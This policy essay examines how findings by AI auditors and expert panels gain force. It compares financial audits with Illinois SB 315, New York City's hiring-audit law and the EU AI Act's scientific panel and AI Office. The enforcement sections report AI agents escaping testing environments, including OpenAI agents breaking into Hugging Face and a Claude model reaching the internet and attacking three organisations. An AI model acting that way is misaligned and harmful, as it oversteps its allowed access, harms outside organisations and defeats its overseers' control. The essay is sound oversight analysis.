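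A company may be more willing to open its files if its rivals do the same. In May 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a risk report that covered four AI companies. If a company can withdraw from a joint report, it may leave no trace, whereas a redaction is visible as long as the evaluator may say that something is missing and whether it matters. For example, if an evaluator found serious weaknesses at one of four companies and that company withdrew after reading the draft, readers would see good results at the other three and might think the whole industry was doing better than it is.

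An evaluator may have to offer companies a right to withdraw to get any of them to take part, particularly the first time. It could limit the damage by announcing the participants at the start and naming any company that later left. It could also set a deadline for leaving that falls before the companies see its conclusions.

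## Auditors and expert panels whose findings a regulator can enforce

METR and other outside reviewers can criticise an AI company's risk report in public, but the company doesn't have to change anything in response. Financial auditors can't give a company orders either, but companies take their opinions much more seriously because securities regulators, stock exchanges and lenders have decided in advance what they will do if an opinion is unfavourable. Illinois, New York City and the European Union have passed laws that connect the findings of AI auditors or experts to a regulator's powers.

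### How a financial audit gets its force

A company's managers write its accounts. An outside accounting firm checks them against a sample of invoices, contracts and bank records, then gives an opinion. A clean opinion means the accounts present the company's finances fairly, and an adverse opinion means they are seriously wrong as a whole. The auditor can't correct the accounts or dismiss the managers who wrote them.

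An auditor's opinion gets its force from regulators, stock exchanges and lenders. Companies listed in the United States must file audited accounts every year, and the Securities and Exchange Commission does not accept accounts with an adverse opinion. A company that receives one has failed to file, so it can lose its stock exchange listing. Many loan agreements also let a bank demand early repayment if the auditor doubts that the company can survive another year.

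Managers know this, so they nearly always correct the accounts before the auditor signs. As a result, adverse opinions on listed companies are extremely rare, and most of an auditor's influence comes from corrections that the public doesn't see.

The regulator also has little left to decide once an auditor issues an adverse opinion, because its staff can reject the filing without investigating the company's books themselves. By contrast, an official who receives a safety warning about an AI model usually has to judge whether the warning is right and whether to act on it.

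Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect auditors, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and it can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies. It found that firms had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 46% of the audits it reviewed in its 2023 inspections and 39% in its 2024 inspections. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because the board deliberately picks many riskier ones, and insufficient evidence doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. Without the inspections, investors would have had no way to learn how often auditors gave clean opinions without enough evidence.

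### Who pays the auditor

An audited company pays its auditor and can hire a different one the next year. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Congress later barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors.

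Research on financial audits gives mixed answers about whether payment affects auditors' opinions. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) studied American companies in financial distress and found that auditors who earned higher fees from a company were no less likely to warn that it might fail. *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?* (Lennox, 2000) estimated what opinions British companies would have received if they had made the opposite choice about whether to change auditors, and concluded that companies did succeed in shopping for better opinions.

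The American study compares larger fees with smaller ones. Clients paid every auditor in it, so it can't show what would happen if somebody else paid. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat comes closer to showing this. Factories there had to hire an auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed this arrangement for about half of 473 factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

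Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the result can't be credited to independent payment alone. Checking the auditors' measurements may have mattered just as much. Financial auditors in rich countries also face lawsuits and inspections, which probably keep them more honest than the auditors in Gujarat were. AI auditing may be closer to Gujarat in this respect, because it is a new business and few people can yet check an auditor's work.

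### Illinois: annual audits of large AI developers

In July 2026 Illinois passed SB 315, the first state law to require outside audits of large AI developers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that California and New York already required developers to publish and report safety information, but not to have anyone else check their compliance. SB 315 covers developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin a year later.

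The developer hires the auditor, who must be independent of it. The audit covers the developer's compliance with the requirements summarised in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models it uses only internally, and must update the framework every year. It must also publish a report before it releases a new frontier model. The law regulates how the results of each audit are reported, kept and published.

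An audit of compliance is easier to do well than an audit of safety, because the auditor can compare what the developer did with what it promised. If a developer's framework requires three tests for hacking ability and its staff ran only two, an auditor can discover this without being an expert on hacking. But a developer whose framework required only those two tests would pass, even if the third would have revealed a danger.

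The auditor can't punish a developer that fails. Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A bad audit would give him evidence, but he would still have to decide to bring a case. For a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion, $3 million is less than three hours' revenue. Publishing a bad audit could cost such a company far more if it frightened customers or investors.

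Lenders and insurers could make the consequences of a failed audit more automatic without a new law. A bank that finances a data centre could require a clean safety audit every year, just as it already requires clean accounts. But developers would then have a stronger motive to look for a lenient auditor. Only a handful of companies will need these audits, so an auditor that offends one of them could lose a large part of its business. The state could guard against this by assigning auditors from an approved list and collecting their fees from the developers.

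### New York City: audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, shows how an audit law can fail before anyone reads an audit. Employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion decisions must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year. They must also post the results and notify candidates, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

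The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each race and gender. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) defines this ratio as the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no passing score, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool. But a rejected applicant could cite the ratio in a discrimination suit, which gives employers a reason not to publish it.

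Employers posted only 19 audits in the law's first six months, and at least 116 in total by early November 2024. For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers. They found audits from 18 (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13.

These figures are not compliance rates, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. An employer that has posted nothing may be breaking the law, may not use such a tool, or may have concluded that its recruiters rely on the tool too little for the law to apply. Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb for acceptable differences. Most hiring tools may be fair by this measure, but employers with worse results also had more reason to decide they were exempt.

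The city agency that enforces the law did little to find violations. State auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. The agency had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing, according to his office's announcement, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The city has promised to improve.

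Requiring every large employer to declare whether it used a covered tool would help. Failing to declare would then be a violation, and a false declaration would be easier to punish than a private opinion about the scope of the law. Illinois has less of this problem because it will be fairly obvious which AI developers earn more than $500 million a year.

### The EU's scientific panel

The European Union's AI Act relies on experts whom the regulator chooses. In June 2026 the European Commission appointed 60 people to a scientific panel that advises its AI Office, which supervises the developers of general-purpose models. According to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, most members work in academia, and they include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Members serve renewable two-year terms. They can't work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

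The panel's main formal power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning that a model may pose a concrete risk across the EU. It can also use an alert to report that a model meets the legal test for "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for the developer. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) explains that the law presumes a model meets this test if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

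An alert doesn't bind anyone. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, which reproduces the text of the Act, the Commission "may" use its powers to look into the matter. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of the members, or 31 of the 60, to vote for an alert. It then gives the AI Office two weeks to take a measure or close the alert. The Office can delay the deadline by asking for more information, because the two weeks start only when the alert is complete.

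The regulation requires the AI Office to give reasons when it refuses to get documents for the panel, but not when it closes an alert. The panel could therefore warn about a dangerous model and learn two weeks later only that the AI Office had closed the file. Members have also signed confidentiality declarations, which could make it hard for them to take their case to the public. A duty to publish reasons for closing an alert, with trade secrets removed, would add little to the AI Office's work.

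The panel also depends on the AI Office for information. Twenty members must support a request for a company's documents, and the AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If it approves the request, only the member leading the task and up to two contributors may see the documents. An alert based on those documents would need 31 votes, so at least 28 would have to come from members who had not read them.

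The rules on pay could also discourage alerts. Members may prepare an alert on their own initiative, but the regulation provides pay only for tasks the AI Office has requested. An expert who suspects a danger that officials haven't noticed may have to investigate it unpaid.

### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office has much stronger powers than its advisers. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes these powers as a sequence. Officials can first demand documents from a developer. If the documents are not enough, or if the panel has issued an alert, officials can evaluate the model, with access to its source code, and may appoint panel members to do so. They can then request changes. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, they can even request that a developer restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it.

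A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If it offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. A voluntary promise to keep monitoring software running during every test, for instance, would then become an obligation that the developer could not change alone.

The table compares the three laws.

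| | Illinois | New York City | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the finding | An auditor the developer hires | An independent auditor, whom employers must arrange | A panel the Commission appoints |
| What the finding concerns | Compliance with the law | Differences in selection rates by race and gender | Risks from a general-purpose model |
| Who can act on it | The state attorney general | A city agency | The Commission, through its AI Office |
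| Largest fine | $3 million for a repeated violation | $1,500 for a repeated violation | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

The EU separates advice from power partly because its courts limit how much discretion an institution can hand to an expert body. The separation is also practical, because a panel of 60 part-time experts can have knowledge that no regulator could afford to employ, while the Commission has the lawyers to defend a decision in court. But both bodies have to agree before anything happens, so a correct finding from the panel has no effect if the Commission isn't interested.

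### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, the Commission went beyond routine requests and asked OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from testing environments. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

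The scientific panel held a special meeting about such incidents on 9 October, then contributed questions to the requests. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to say how often models had broken out, whether this affected the EU, and what they had changed since. That account covers the panel's work up to 23 November and mentions no qualified alert.

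The panel has therefore had some influence without using its formal power. Its members helped decide what the companies would be asked, which can matter a great deal when a company volunteers little information. But the incidents were already public, so the regulator didn't need an alert to learn about them. An alert would be more valuable for a danger that the AI Office had missed or preferred not to pursue, and nobody yet knows how officials would respond to such an alert.

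The Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report that Stanciuc (2026) summarises in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

The investigations may face a basic legal objection because the AI Act exempts research, and the agents escaped while the companies were testing them. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers such escapes. Bloomberg's sources thought the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risks properly. If the companies' lawyers successfully argue that the Act does not apply, the panel could warn the AI Office about a danger during testing, but the office might have no power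 to act until the model was on the market.

Staffing is another limit. In June 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Christoph cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people work solely on supervising general-purpose models by 2030. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which Pour Demain and other groups urge EU leaders to use the full range of penalties, including removal from the market. The groups object that the law's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify what developers declare, such as how much computing power they used and how their models performed in tests.

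### Voluntary testing and a forced withdrawal in the United States

Since 2024, the US government has tested some AI models before release, under agreements that developers could decline to sign. In June 2026 an executive order called for a broader voluntary framework, in which developers would give officials access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement.

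The same month, the government showed that it could stop a model without any such requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict what companies may send or sell abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 after the government asked it to. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amount to licensing in practice.

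A request for voluntary testing puts more pressure on a company when the government making it has just forced a competitor to withdraw its best products. The company may agree to delay a release because it fears an export order, even if the evaluators have no power over it. That fear could make the evaluators' advice very effective, but it could also let officials block a model for reasons unrelated to safety. In November, The Information reported that the administration would not disclose how its testing framework worked (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). Outsiders can't check whether a company received a warning, or whether the evidence justified one.

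Under all three main proposals in Congress, evaluators' findings could lead to a blocked release. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, compares the proposals. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of advanced models and let the government stop dangerous ones. None had become law by early December.

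| Proposal | Sponsor | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Approval required before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators placed inside AI companies |

In each case, evaluators would supply the evidence and the government could block a model. Schiff's requirement would make the most difference if officials were slow or reluctant to act, because a model would stay blocked until they approved it. An understaffed regulator could also delay safe models.

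Evaluators inside a company would see problems earlier than those who are given a finished model and a deadline for testing it, but they might need to rotate between companies. Bank regulators have long stationed examiners inside large banks, and move them between banks so that they don't grow too close to the staff. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to begin, which is a long time when AI companies release new models every few months.

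### Where the chain can break

A finding protects the public only if several people do their part. Suppose 100 AI models are dangerous enough that a regulator ought to stop them. Evaluators notice the danger in 80% of these models and report it plainly in 90% of the cases they notice. The regulator acts on half of the reports, and half of its actions come before the damage is done. The number of models stopped in time is

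100 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 18

The evaluators in this example are good at their work, but most of the dangerous models still get through. Training the evaluators to notice every danger would raise the number of dangerous models stopped only from 18 to about 23, while making the regulator act on every report would raise it to 36.

A law could attach an automatic consequence to a bad finding, as securities rules do for accounts. But the evaluator would then face more pressure to soften the finding, since everyone would know it meant the end of a product. If evaluators reported only half of the dangers they noticed, the total would fall from 36 to 20, hardly better than before. Financial auditors have the same difficulty when they doubt a company will survive, because saying so can lead lenders to call in their loans. An automatic rule therefore works best with auditors whom the company can't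 choose or dismiss.

An automatic rule also turns the evaluator's mistakes into binding decisions. Financial auditors apply detailed accounting standards, and two competent firms should usually reach the same opinion on the same books. Tests for dangerous AI abilities are much less settled. It would make sense to apply automatic rules first to findings that leave little room for judgment, such as a required test that nobody ran or a safeguard that was switched off.

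Delay is easier to fix. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July, and by early December the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. During those months OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Investigators may need a year to decide whether a company broke the law, but they can decide sooner whether a release should wait. A law could let an expert panel, by majority vote, hold a release for a short period, perhaps 14 days. The hold would then end unless the regulator extended it. The regulator would still make the final decision, but would have to make it before the model was released. Because each unnecessary hold would delay a developer by two weeks, a legislature might limit the panel to two or three a year.
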